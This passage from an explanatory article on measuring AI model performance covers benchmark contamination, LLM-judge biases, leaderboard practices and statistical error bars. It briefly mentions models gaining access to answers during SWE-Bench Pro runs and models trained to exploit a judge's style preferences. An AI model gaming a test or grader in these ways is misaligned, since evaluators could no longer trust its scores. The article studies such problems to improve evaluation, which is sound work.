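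Evaluators responded by changing the test environment. Epoch AI deletes everything recorded after the issue and blocks network access, and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar measures. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports altering the official environment for the same reason. SWE-Bench Pro scores may therefore differ in whether the model could access the answers during the run.

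Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in June 2026. With the change, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. DeepSWE also had different tasks, so the change in ranking doesn't isolate the effect of copying. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, which gave OpenAI a commercial interest in the audit it published in July. The current index uses neither benchmark, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

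### Correcting a score by hand

Someone with access to the patches can correct a score without measuring f and g directly. Let s be the observed score, a the share of the model's passes that turn out to be wrong, and b the share of its failures that turn out to be correct. Then:

true rate = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

In the example of models A and B, a reviewer would find that 4% of A's passes were wrong and 24% of its failures were correct. That gives 0.50 × 0.96 + 0.50 × 0.24 = 60%, A's true rate. For B, the shares would be about 8% and 6%, which gives 55%. The reviewer has to check both passes and failures for both models, because rechecking only the failures can never lower a score. Hiding which model wrote each patch also helps.

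The number of patches the reviewer checks also matters. If the reviewer checked a random 50 of A's failures, the 24% estimate would be uncertain by about 12 points in either direction. That alone would make A's corrected score uncertain by 6 points, more than its true lead over B.

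## Grading with language models and human votes

A grader has to read two explanations of the pens question to judge which would help a confused pupil more, because neither an answer key nor a set of tests can show this. On benchmarks for open-ended tasks like this, the grader is usually a language model or a member of the public who votes on a website. In both cases, the measured gap between two models depends partly on how the evaluator set up the grading.

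### Scores, comparisons and ratings

In the simplest design, the judge reads one response and scores it against a rubric, a written description of what a good response contains. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared five grading methods, using five models as judges on four benchmarks that experts had graded. The simplest method, a single rubric, worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points. In several cases it was at least as accurate as non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse, and methods that refined the prompt often added noise. Going through a list of items may still help small models or tasks with many criteria.

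Judges may also fail to distinguish between criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four older judges rate responses for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. The five ratings left between 26% and 90% of the variation in the verdicts unexplained. Most of the ratings were almost perfectly correlated with each other, with rank correlations above 0.93, so these judges' high marks for correctness may have reflected little more than general approval.

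In a pairwise design, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This avoids having to decide what "4 out of 5" means, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models. Comparing 22 models with each other takes 231 pairs for every prompt. Many benchmarks save money by comparing every model with one fixed reference model, called the anchor, and ranking the models by how often they beat it.

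When models have faced different opponents, a plain win rate is unfair to those that met stronger ones. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength θᵢ and assumes that:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

A program finds the model strengths that make the observed results most probable. If A beats B 60% of the time, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C 60% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if A and C were never compared. Chatbot Arena, the best-known voting site, counts a tie as half a win for each side and converts the strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings. A 10-point lead means winning about 51% of votes.

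The formula describes each model with one number, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It will still produce a ranking from such results. Feuer and colleagues found that converting verdicts to ratings made almost all the unexplained variation disappear, although the verdicts themselves were still as noisy. The ratings are also relative, so the top model may still be bad at the task.

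### Position, length and self-preference

Some judges favour whichever response they see first. Suppose a judge does this on 20% of pairs, regardless of content, and prefers model A to model B on 60% of the rest. A will win 68% of comparisons if it always appears first and 48% if it always appears second. Randomising the order gives 58%, which correctly puts A ahead but slightly understates its lead.

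Judges vary greatly in how much the order of two responses biases their verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine companies. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations for which experts had chosen the better response, the first response's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent judge when shown the same pair again in the same order, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Repeating a test in the same order therefore won't reveal this bias, but swapping the responses will. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that swapping the order changed 32% of the verdicts of a small Qwen judge and 14.7% of those of the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7.

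Evidence is mixed on whether judges favor longer responses. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between the difference in length and the verdict, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to responses in LLMBar, a benchmark designed to mislead judges, and measured a length bias of 0.547 for the small Qwen judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. The padding test is more direct because only the length changes. When models write as they normally do, length probably affects verdicts less than it did in 2023, but a developer who deliberately padded responses might still get better verdicts from some judges.

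Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour responses from its own model family. It is difficult to measure because those responses might be better, so an evaluator needs independent grades for the same responses to distinguish bias from quality. *Skewed Score* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a statistical model that estimates self-preference and length bias, with the uncertainty of each estimate, but demonstrates it only on simulated data. A simpler precaution is to choose a judge from a model family that isn't being evaluated.

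Judges can also be too lenient. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that judge models, especially small ones, tended to pass a response when uncertain, and that some passed dummy answers such as "Yes" and "Sure". Like weak code tests, a lenient judge makes the gap between the models it grades look smaller.

Taking several votes from the same judge does little to fix these problems, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. When Yang and colleagues took five votes instead of one, the small Qwen judge's accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

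### Why 80% agreement can mean nothing

Developers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. The trouble is that a judge can agree with people by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and people would agree if the judge gave the same proportions of passes and fails but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. All three hypothetical judges below agree with people on 80 of 100 responses.

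| Judge | Passed by people | Passed by judge | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 80 | 100 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Passes as many as people do | 80 | 80 | 80% | 68% | 0.38 |
| Same, with harder responses | 50 | 50 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |

The first judge is useless, since it would give every model 100%. Raw agreement can't distinguish it from the other two.

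On MT-Bench, the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested had raw agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement can explain only part of this difference, although the paper gives it as the cause. If chance agreement is one-third, as the paper assumes, 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. Much of the difference probably comes from how the judges handle ties, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie and the kappa apparently includes them.

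A judge that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify the objectively correct response. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th on MT-Bench to 5th on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks tested. Small differences on MT-Bench exaggerate these changes in rank, because all 21 kappa scores there lie within 0.14 of each other, whereas on JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88. The two benchmarks also measure different skills, and predicting which response people will like is little help in spotting an error in a proof. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the judges' reasoning where they could, so some of these models may do better in normal use.

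How often a grader agrees with people on individual responses also doesn't determine how well it ranks models. In *Judging the Judges*, simple word matching ranked models about as well as the best language-model judges did, though it agreed with people much less often. As with code tests, errors that affect every model equally can leave the ranking unchanged.

### Choosing the anchor, the scale and the judge's version

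A very strong model makes a poor anchor, though evaluators often choose one. If the anchor beats both A and B on a prompt, evaluators can't tell from that result which of the two is better. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai et al., 2026) tested each of 22 models as the anchor on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, with five different judges. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so about two-thirds of the comparisons were wasted. Models near the middle of the ranking made the best anchors.

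The researchers used Kendall's τ to compare each resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Depending on the judge, τ was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best anchor than with the worst. When every model faced every other, τ was 0.18 higher with the best judge than with the worst. The choice of anchor therefore deserves at least as much attention as the choice of judge.

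Human votes have this problem too. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) used human votes from Chatbot Arena to rank models only by their results against a single opponent. The correlation with the official ranking was below 0.6 for every choice of opponent, though part of the disagreement must come from using fewer votes.

An anchor also makes small gaps harder to detect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if one model wins 55% of the informative comparisons, an evaluator needs 617 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting its lead. With o3 as the anchor, getting that many would take 1,372 prompts, nearly twice as many as the benchmark contains. When choosing between two models, it is better to compare them directly. Even with three models, comparing every pair takes no more evaluations than using an outside anchor.

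With rubric scores, the evaluator must choose a scale instead of an anchor. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six model judges score the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the average human score and the average judge score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. The differences were small, and on the 25 items from MT-Bench the 0-to-10 scale had the highest agreement. Agreement varied more between types of task. On the 0-to-5 scale, it was 0.905 for rating how similar two sentences are and 0.517 for MT-Bench. On open-ended tasks, some judges also gave noticeably different scores to the same response when only the scale changed, so it isn't safe to compare two published results by converting an 8 out of 10 to a 4 out of 5.

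Replacing the judge with a newer version can change a ranking even if every response stays the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges score machine-learning research proposals.

| Change of judge | Effect on scores | Share of the top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient overall | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Harsher on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones | 39% |
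| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Same score for 93% of proposals | 59% |

Some of this turnover is noise. Mistral's 59% was only 14 points above the turnover between two runs of the same version, compared with 12 points for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. Gemma's change is perhaps the most troublesome for a benchmark because it would widen the gap between a good model and a poor one even though neither had changed, and subtracting a constant from the new scores wouldn't correct it. The new Mistral still wrote a different justification for each proposal, so its responses looked normal to anyone who didn't check the numbers. It could still distinguish good from bad on code reviews, so a judge's reliability on one task doesn't guarantee its reliability on another.

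Newer judges aren't reliably better. Yang and colleagues tested successive Qwen and MiniMax judges on four datasets, and only the step from Qwen's 1.7-billion-parameter model to its 4-billion one brought a clear improvement. Benchmark maintainers who change the judge should also regrade the old models, because otherwise a new model's lead may come from the new judge.

### Wide fields and close races

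AlpacaEval, a benchmark that used a model judge and an anchor, became popular partly because its rankings closely matched Chatbot Arena's. Xu and colleagues confirmed this for the full set of models, finding a Kendall's τ of 0.86 for the version that adjusts for length. But the correlation fell to 0.19 for pairs of models whose AlpacaEval scores were less than 2 points apart, which was about the size of improvement that research papers were reporting. These correlations mean that AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena put about 93% of all pairs in the same order but only about 60% of the close ones, where chance would give 50%. Correlations were also low for close pairs on several similar benchmarks.

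Some of this fall is inevitable because human ratings have errors too. When two models are almost equal, even a perfect judge would often disagree with the voters about which is ahead. Still, a 1-point gain on AlpacaEval is very weak evidence that people will prefer the new model.

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion about pairwise judging. They took five benchmarks with known answers, removed the options from multiple-choice questions, and had a judge compare pairs of responses without seeing the answer key. On four of the benchmarks, the resulting Bradley-Terry ranking had a Spearman's rank correlation above 0.9 with the ranking by accuracy.

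The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, asks factual questions, and the judge, gpt-oss-20b, could answer only 4.9% of them itself. It still put 80% of model pairs in the right order when it compared responses two at a time, but only 62% when it marked each response right or wrong. Comparing two responses seems to be easier for a weak judge than deciding whether either is right, although one of the four weak judges tested did better when marking each response separately.

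Style had little influence on these rankings. In about 58% of comparisons, both responses were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on something other than correctness. Yet correcting for length, formatting and self-preference barely changed the order. "Echo", a fault in which a model keeps repeating itself after its final answer, did affect the judge's choices. Adding echo to a response cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29% when both responses were right or both were wrong, but had no clear effect when only one was right. Weaker models were more prone to echo, so penalising it happened to improve the ranking.

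The two papers' findings conflict less than their headline numbers appear to. Remeli and Hardt's rankings averaged 0.80 on Kendall's τ, the measure Xu and colleagues used, slightly lower than AlpacaEval's 0.86 for a full set of models. Remeli and Hardt also left out models whose accuracies were within a point of each other. They report that this made little difference to the overall correlation, but an overall correlation is weak evidence of how well close pairs are ranked.

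Their result should apply when an evaluator wants to rank a wide range of models on questions that have right answers, particularly if writing an answer key would be expensive. Xu and colleagues' finding is the better guide when the leading models are a point or two apart, or when the task is a matter of taste. Neither paper tested models trained to score well with the judge, and such training could turn small style effects into large ones.

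### LMArena and the votes of the public

Chatbot Arena, now run by LMArena, lets anyone enter a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Because people bring their own prompts, it covers uses that benchmark designers might not think of. But it can measure only what voters notice, and a voter who asks a medical question may be unable to tell which response is right.

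Voters may also be swayed by presentation. LMArena's response is style control, which adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ − w·x))

Here x is the difference between the two responses in length and in their use of headings, bold text and lists, and w is the estimated effect of each difference on votes. Suppose a wordy model beats a brief one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the difference in length is enough to produce those odds, judging by votes across the site, style control rates the two models as equal. This is fair if the extra words are padding, but it underrates the wordy model if they include a worked example that helped the reader. The rankings with and without style control are therefore both worth reading, and a model that leads in only one of them probably leads because of style.

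A more serious dispute is over access to private testing. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied 2 million votes on 243 models and found that LMArena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good.

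Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts. The experiment didn't show that the model had improved at anything else. Arena had also removed 205 of the 243 models, mostly without announcing it. This can make ratings less reliable because the remaining models share fewer opponents.

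Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. LMArena disputed the findings when the paper came out. It invited all developers to submit more models and argued that a developer isn't treated unfairly when another chooses to run more tests. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about access, but not to the one about hidden results. Even if every company had the same opportunity, a reader who sees one rating needs to know whether it was the only one or the best of 27. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, but they recommend setting a public limit on the number of versions tested and permanently publishing every score.

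A model's first place can also depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) developed a fast way to estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models. They removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings in full. MIT's *Study* (2026), a news article about the work, reports that removing two of more than 57,000 votes changed the top model. On MT-Bench, where experts judged responses to carefully written prompts, changing the top model required removing 83 of 2,575 votes.

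The method looks for the most damaging votes, so losing two at random would almost never have this effect. The result shows that the top two models were practically tied, and readers should treat them that way whatever their order on the leaderboard. Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher, said that some of the influential votes looked like mistakes in which the user chose the clearly worse response. Replacing people with model judges wouldn't necessarily help, since Huang and colleagues found that neither kind of ranking was consistently more fragile.

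### When to use a judge, and how to check it

An answer key, a set of tests or a database query is usually a better choice than a language model judge if it can determine whether a response is right. A judge makes sense when assessing quality requires reading the responses and there are too many for people to grade. It is good enough for narrowing twenty models down to five, but people should read the responses when choosing between the last two, or at least read enough of them to correct the judge's scores.

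Before relying on a judge, an evaluator should have people grade a random sample of responses from every model in the comparison, without knowing which model wrote each response or what the judge decided. The graders should be people whose opinion matters for the task, such as teachers for the pens explanations. Two people should grade some of the same responses, because their agreement indicates how much agreement to expect from the judge. Yang and colleagues found that on one dataset the best judge had a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.92 for people, so there was plenty of room for improvement. On another, the judge reached 0.62 and people 0.56, so a better judge would have been hard to recognise.

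Pairwise judges also need to be tested with the order of the responses swapped. If the two verdicts disagree, the evaluator can count the pair as a tie. Norman and colleagues also recommend at least three repeated runs and a second benchmark of a different type. When an evaluator changes judges, Zhang and Yang propose a trial of about 200 calls on examples of known quality. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the evaluator shouldn't use it. If it changes the ranking, everything needs regrading. If it is only harsher or more lenient, adjusting the scores may be enough. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds for these decisions after seeing much of their data, and have since tried them on only two other pairs of judges.

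The human grades can also correct the judge's scores, just as rechecked patches can correct a coding score:

corrected score = judge's score on all responses − (judge's score − human score on the sample)

Suppose a judge passes 70% of model A's responses and 66% of model B's. People also grade a random sample of 100 responses from each model, and on those samples the judge's pass rate is 6 points higher than theirs for A and 1 point higher for B. The corrected scores are 64% and 65%, so A's lead disappears. Subtracting the same correction from both scores would have left A's 4-point lead unchanged.

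That doesn't show that B is better, however. If the judge and the human graders disagree on 15% of responses, samples of this size leave the corrected gap uncertain by about 11 points in either direction. Grading 400 responses from each model would reduce the uncertainty to about 5 points, which is still far larger than the one-point difference between 64% and 65%.

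## Telling a real gap from chance

Model A solved 64 of the 100 arithmetic problems and model B solved 60. With a different 100 problems of the same kind, or a second run, either score could easily have been a few points higher or lower. To judge whether A's lead is more than luck, an evaluator divides the gap by its standard error, the typical size of the part due to chance. Estimating the standard error correctly is the hard part. If two models were equally good, the ratio would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 in only 5% of comparisons, so a gap that large counts as significant at the 95% level.

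### From one score to a gap

Suppose a model passes a randomly drawn item with probability p. The verdict is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance, the average squared distance from p, is:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score.

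If two models' results are independent, the variances of their scores add up, so the standard error of the gap is √(1.8² + 1.8²) = 2.5 points. The gap must then reach about 5 points to be significant. But models that take the same test tend to fail the same hard items. If the benchmark happens to contain easy items, both scores rise, and that luck cancels out of the gap. With r as the correlation between the models' item results, the formula becomes:

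SE of gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

With r = 0.5, the standard error of the gap falls to 1.8 points, and a gap of 3.5 points is enough.

Counting disagreements gives the same answer. If A alone solves b items and B alone solves c, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is:

SE of gap = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Two models that score 80% with a correlation of 0.5 disagree on about 80 of the 500 items, compared with 160 if their results were independent. One model is significantly ahead if it answers at least 49 of those 80 correctly. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) used this formula to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and the paired errors were 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones.

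For the arithmetic problems, the significance of the 4-point gap depends on how many problems both models solved. If A alone solved 40 and B alone solved 36, the standard error is 8.7 points and the gap could easily be chance. If A solved everything B did plus four more, the standard error is 2.0 points and the gap looks just significant. However, this is still weak evidence, because two equally good models would split four disagreements like coin tosses, and four tosses all land the same way one time in eight. The standard error formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that fails when there are few disagreements. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, calculates the exact probability when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

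The usual error bars on a single score can also be too narrow when a benchmark is small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. For a model that gets 20 out of 20, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 84% to 100%.

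Many leaderboards publish only total scores, which leaves r, the correlation between two models' item scores, unknown. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a gap is usually close to the standard error of a single score. This corresponds to an r of about 0.5, which is a reasonable default for two models with similar scores on items marked right or wrong.

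A true gap must be larger than the significance threshold for a test to detect it reliably. If A's true lead is exactly at the 3.5-point threshold, the measured lead will fall below 3.5 about half the time, and the test will miss it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true lead must be 2.8 standard errors.

| Items (scores near 80%) | Gap needed if independent | Gap needed with correlation 0.5 | True gap detected 80% of the time, correlation 0.5 |
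|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1 points | 7.8 points | 11.2 points |
| 500 | 5.0 points | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 2,000 | 2.5 points | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 5,000 | 1.6 points | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |

Many agent benchmarks are smaller than any of these. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the current version of that command-line benchmark has 66 tasks, so two models near 80% would have to differ by almost 10 points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance. Wang doesn't think that very hard tasks make up for having few of them, except for feats such as solving a famous open problem, where one success is convincing.

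### Items that come in groups

These formulas treat every item as a fresh draw. But a reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may fail most of them. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which takes account of how results within each group vary together. For groups of m items whose results have correlation ρ within a group, it is approximately:

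clustered SE = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, so many questions share a passage. On real results from Anthropic's models, accounting for this clustering tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and the same correction raised its standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Its 2,500 items therefore carry about as much information as 700 independent ones. The 544 prompts of Humanity's First Exam also need the correction because they come in 136 families. When comparing two models, the evaluator applies the correction to the differences between their results on each item.

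### Variation between runs

A model's score can also vary between runs on the same items. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 agent set-ups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs was often about 1.5 points, so two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time.

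Much of this variation can come from a limited set of borderline tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), another coding benchmark, ran one agent five times on each of 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied, and one model's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. It is better to run every item K times and average the results, which shrinks only part of the error:

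SE² = (variance between items + variance within items / K) / n

In Miller's worked example with 198 items, running each item ten times instead of once lowers the smallest gap that a test can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7. (The published figures are 13.2 and 7.5, but they use a variance of 1/9 where the article's assumptions give 1/12.) Wang found that variation between runs on the same item usually causes most of the error in a paired comparison, so averaging over runs helps a lot. On HumanEval's 164 programming exercises, two models scoring near 50% need a gap of 11 points to be told apart without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging.

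Averaging can't remove the luck of which items the benchmark contains. An error bar based only on the spread between runs is therefore suitable for benchmark accuracy, which concerns these exact items, but too narrow for generalized accuracy, which concerns all similar ones. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* proposes estimating the second with a mixed model, which in simple form is:

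log-odds of a pass = model's ability − item's difficulty

The method estimates the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together. Applied to 22 models on three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did. It requires more assumptions than averaging, but the evaluator can check some of them against the data. The difficulty estimates can also help identify faulty items.

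### The best of several attempts

Running a model ten times and publishing only the highest score raises the reported result without improving the model. The best of two runs exceeds the average by about 0.56 standard deviations, the best of five by 1.16, the best of ten by 1.54 and the best of 27 by 2.0. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the best of ten runs scores about 2.3 points above the average.

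If the attempts are different versions of a model, the best one may owe part of its lead to a real improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) accounts for this with h², the share of the variation in measured results that reflects real differences:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × κσ

If half the variation is real, the measured gain of the best of ten is still about 1.2 points too high. Testing the winner again on fresh items removes this bias, as long as the developer publishes the new score whatever it is. The same arithmetic applies to private testing on LMArena.

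A leaderboard also selects for luck in this way, even if every developer submits one model and runs it once, because the top model is likely to have been lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew random samples about half the size of the benchmark, ranked the entries on each, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After scaling this excess to the full benchmark, they lowered the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The order also changed considerably between samples, and 13 entries ended up in the top tier.

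The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Those seven may still be real gains, because the previous record was probably inflated too, which would cancel out some of the inflation. A paired test against the previous leader would be a better check.

### Near the ceiling

As scores approach 100%, the same relative reduction in failures produces a smaller gap in scores. Halving the failure rate from 20% to 10% adds 10 points, while halving it from 2% to 1% adds one. On 500 items, the second improvement means 5 failures instead of 10. Even if the weaker model failed the same five items and five more, the models would disagree on only five items, and between equally good models, five disagreements would all favour the same one by chance one time in 16. A benchmark of this size therefore can't reliably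 detect that a model has halved a 2% failure rate.

Flawed items hide more of the difference. If 25 of the 500 items are impossible to pass, and models A and B solve 99% and 97% of the rest, B makes three times as many real mistakes as A. But they score 94.1% and 92.2%, and B seems to fail only about 1.3 times as often, because about 84% of A's failures are on flawed items.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check whether a benchmark is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the strongest models, before choosing it. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench removed saturated tasks, repaired faulty ones and adjusted time and memory limits so that fewer runs failed for lack of resources. Repairs and better limits reduce error, but removing tasks that every model solves only enlarges the percentage gaps between models. Suppose model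 A solves 49 items that model B fails, and B solves 31 that A fails. A's lead is 3.6 points on 500 items and 7.2 points after the removal of 250 that both solved, but the evidence that A is better is practically the same.

### Signal and noise in model development

Developers face a related problem when they test training methods on small models to predict which will work best on larger ones. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) studies which benchmarks are reliable for this. It defines signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over the last few saved versions of a training run, also divided by the average.

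One study used models of 60 to 750 million parameters, trained on 25 different bodies of text, to predict which text would produce the better model at 1 billion parameters. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted well how often a benchmark got the order right. The ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation in this accuracy between benchmarks (R² = 0.626).

More items don't necessarily improve the ratio. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios gave better predictions than using the full benchmark. Faulty items may be one reason. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of items, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But with 57 subjects in MMLU, we would expect an overlap of about seven by chance, so the link is fairly weak.

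Changing the metric had a larger effect. When Heineman and colleagues replaced exact matching on GSM8K with a continuous measure of the probability the model gave the correct answer, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0. The order of models with 150 million parameters matched the order at 1 billion for 77% of pairs. With exact matching it had matched for 46%, which is no better than guessing. These models were too small to solve many of the problems, so a continuous metric would probably help less with models that can solve them. The ratio also doesn't account for chance in which items a benchmark contains, so a high ratio doesn't make a particular gap statistically significant.

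### Significant gaps with the wrong cause

A standard error accounts only for chance. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were 6 points higher with the most generous computing set-up than with the most restricted one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. If two developers had tested equally good models on those two set-ups, they would have found a statistically significant gap that had nothing to do with the models.

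The success criterion and the grader can have the same effect. Qwen3-14B led Qwen3-8B by 16 points on MATH-500, which is about six standard errors even if we treat the results as independent and ignore the repeated attempts. The lead disappeared when the grader accepted other answer formats. Systematic errors in code tests can likewise favour one model on every run, so adding items or runs makes the false lead look more certain.

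The evaluator should read both models' responses to the items that only one of them got right, since the whole gap comes from those items. For two models near 80% on 500 items, there are about 80 such pairs of responses, few enough for one person to read.

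## Checking whether a gain holds on new questions

Model A could lose its lead on 100 new arithmetic problems that the same people wrote to the same instructions, even if its lead on the original 100 is too large to be luck and the grader read every answer correctly. The formulas for generalized accuracy assume that the published problems did not influence either model's development, but developers can let this happen without meaning to.

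### How a lead gets tied to the published items

The most obvious cause is memorisation. Language models train on huge collections of web text, which often include published benchmarks and their answers. A model that has seen the pens question may write 19 without calculating, and may write 19 again when a new version has 16 boxes instead of 15. The training data needn't contain an exact copy. *Soft Contamination* studies training items that match a test item in substance but share no sequence of words with it, such as a problem about a baker who packs 15 trays of 12 rolls and sends 7 to each of 23 shops. Training on such items can also improve results on test items that have no equivalent in the training data.

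A developer who never uses the test items can still train a model on thousands of others in the same format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and don't consider it cheating. It includes adding question-and-answer templates to the training text, or choosing the text by how well trial models trained on it do on benchmarks. One direct way to choose the text, described in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), is to score documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keep the top 10% of the text. A gain from such training will usually hold on new items in the same format, but it may vanish when the format changes.

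The third cause is repeated selection. When a developer keeps the highest-scoring of many versions, part of its score is luck with those particular items, and the effect is larger on smaller tests. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so a score near 75% has a standard error of 0.2 points, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good versions would score only about 0.6 points too high. On a 30-question exam such as AIME, a score near 50% has a standard error of 9 points, and the highest-scoring of 20 equally good versions would score about 17 points too high. These estimates assume that the versions' errors are independent. Real versions fail many of the same items, which reduces the effect, but using each score to guide the next version can increase it.

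### Rebuilding ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same ImageNet pictures for almost a decade, and many suspected that the scores had become inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by recreating the test set with new images. They took pictures from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, paid crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions, and ended up with 10,000 images. They then ran published classifiers on both test sets.

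| Classifier | Original images | New images | Original rank | New rank |
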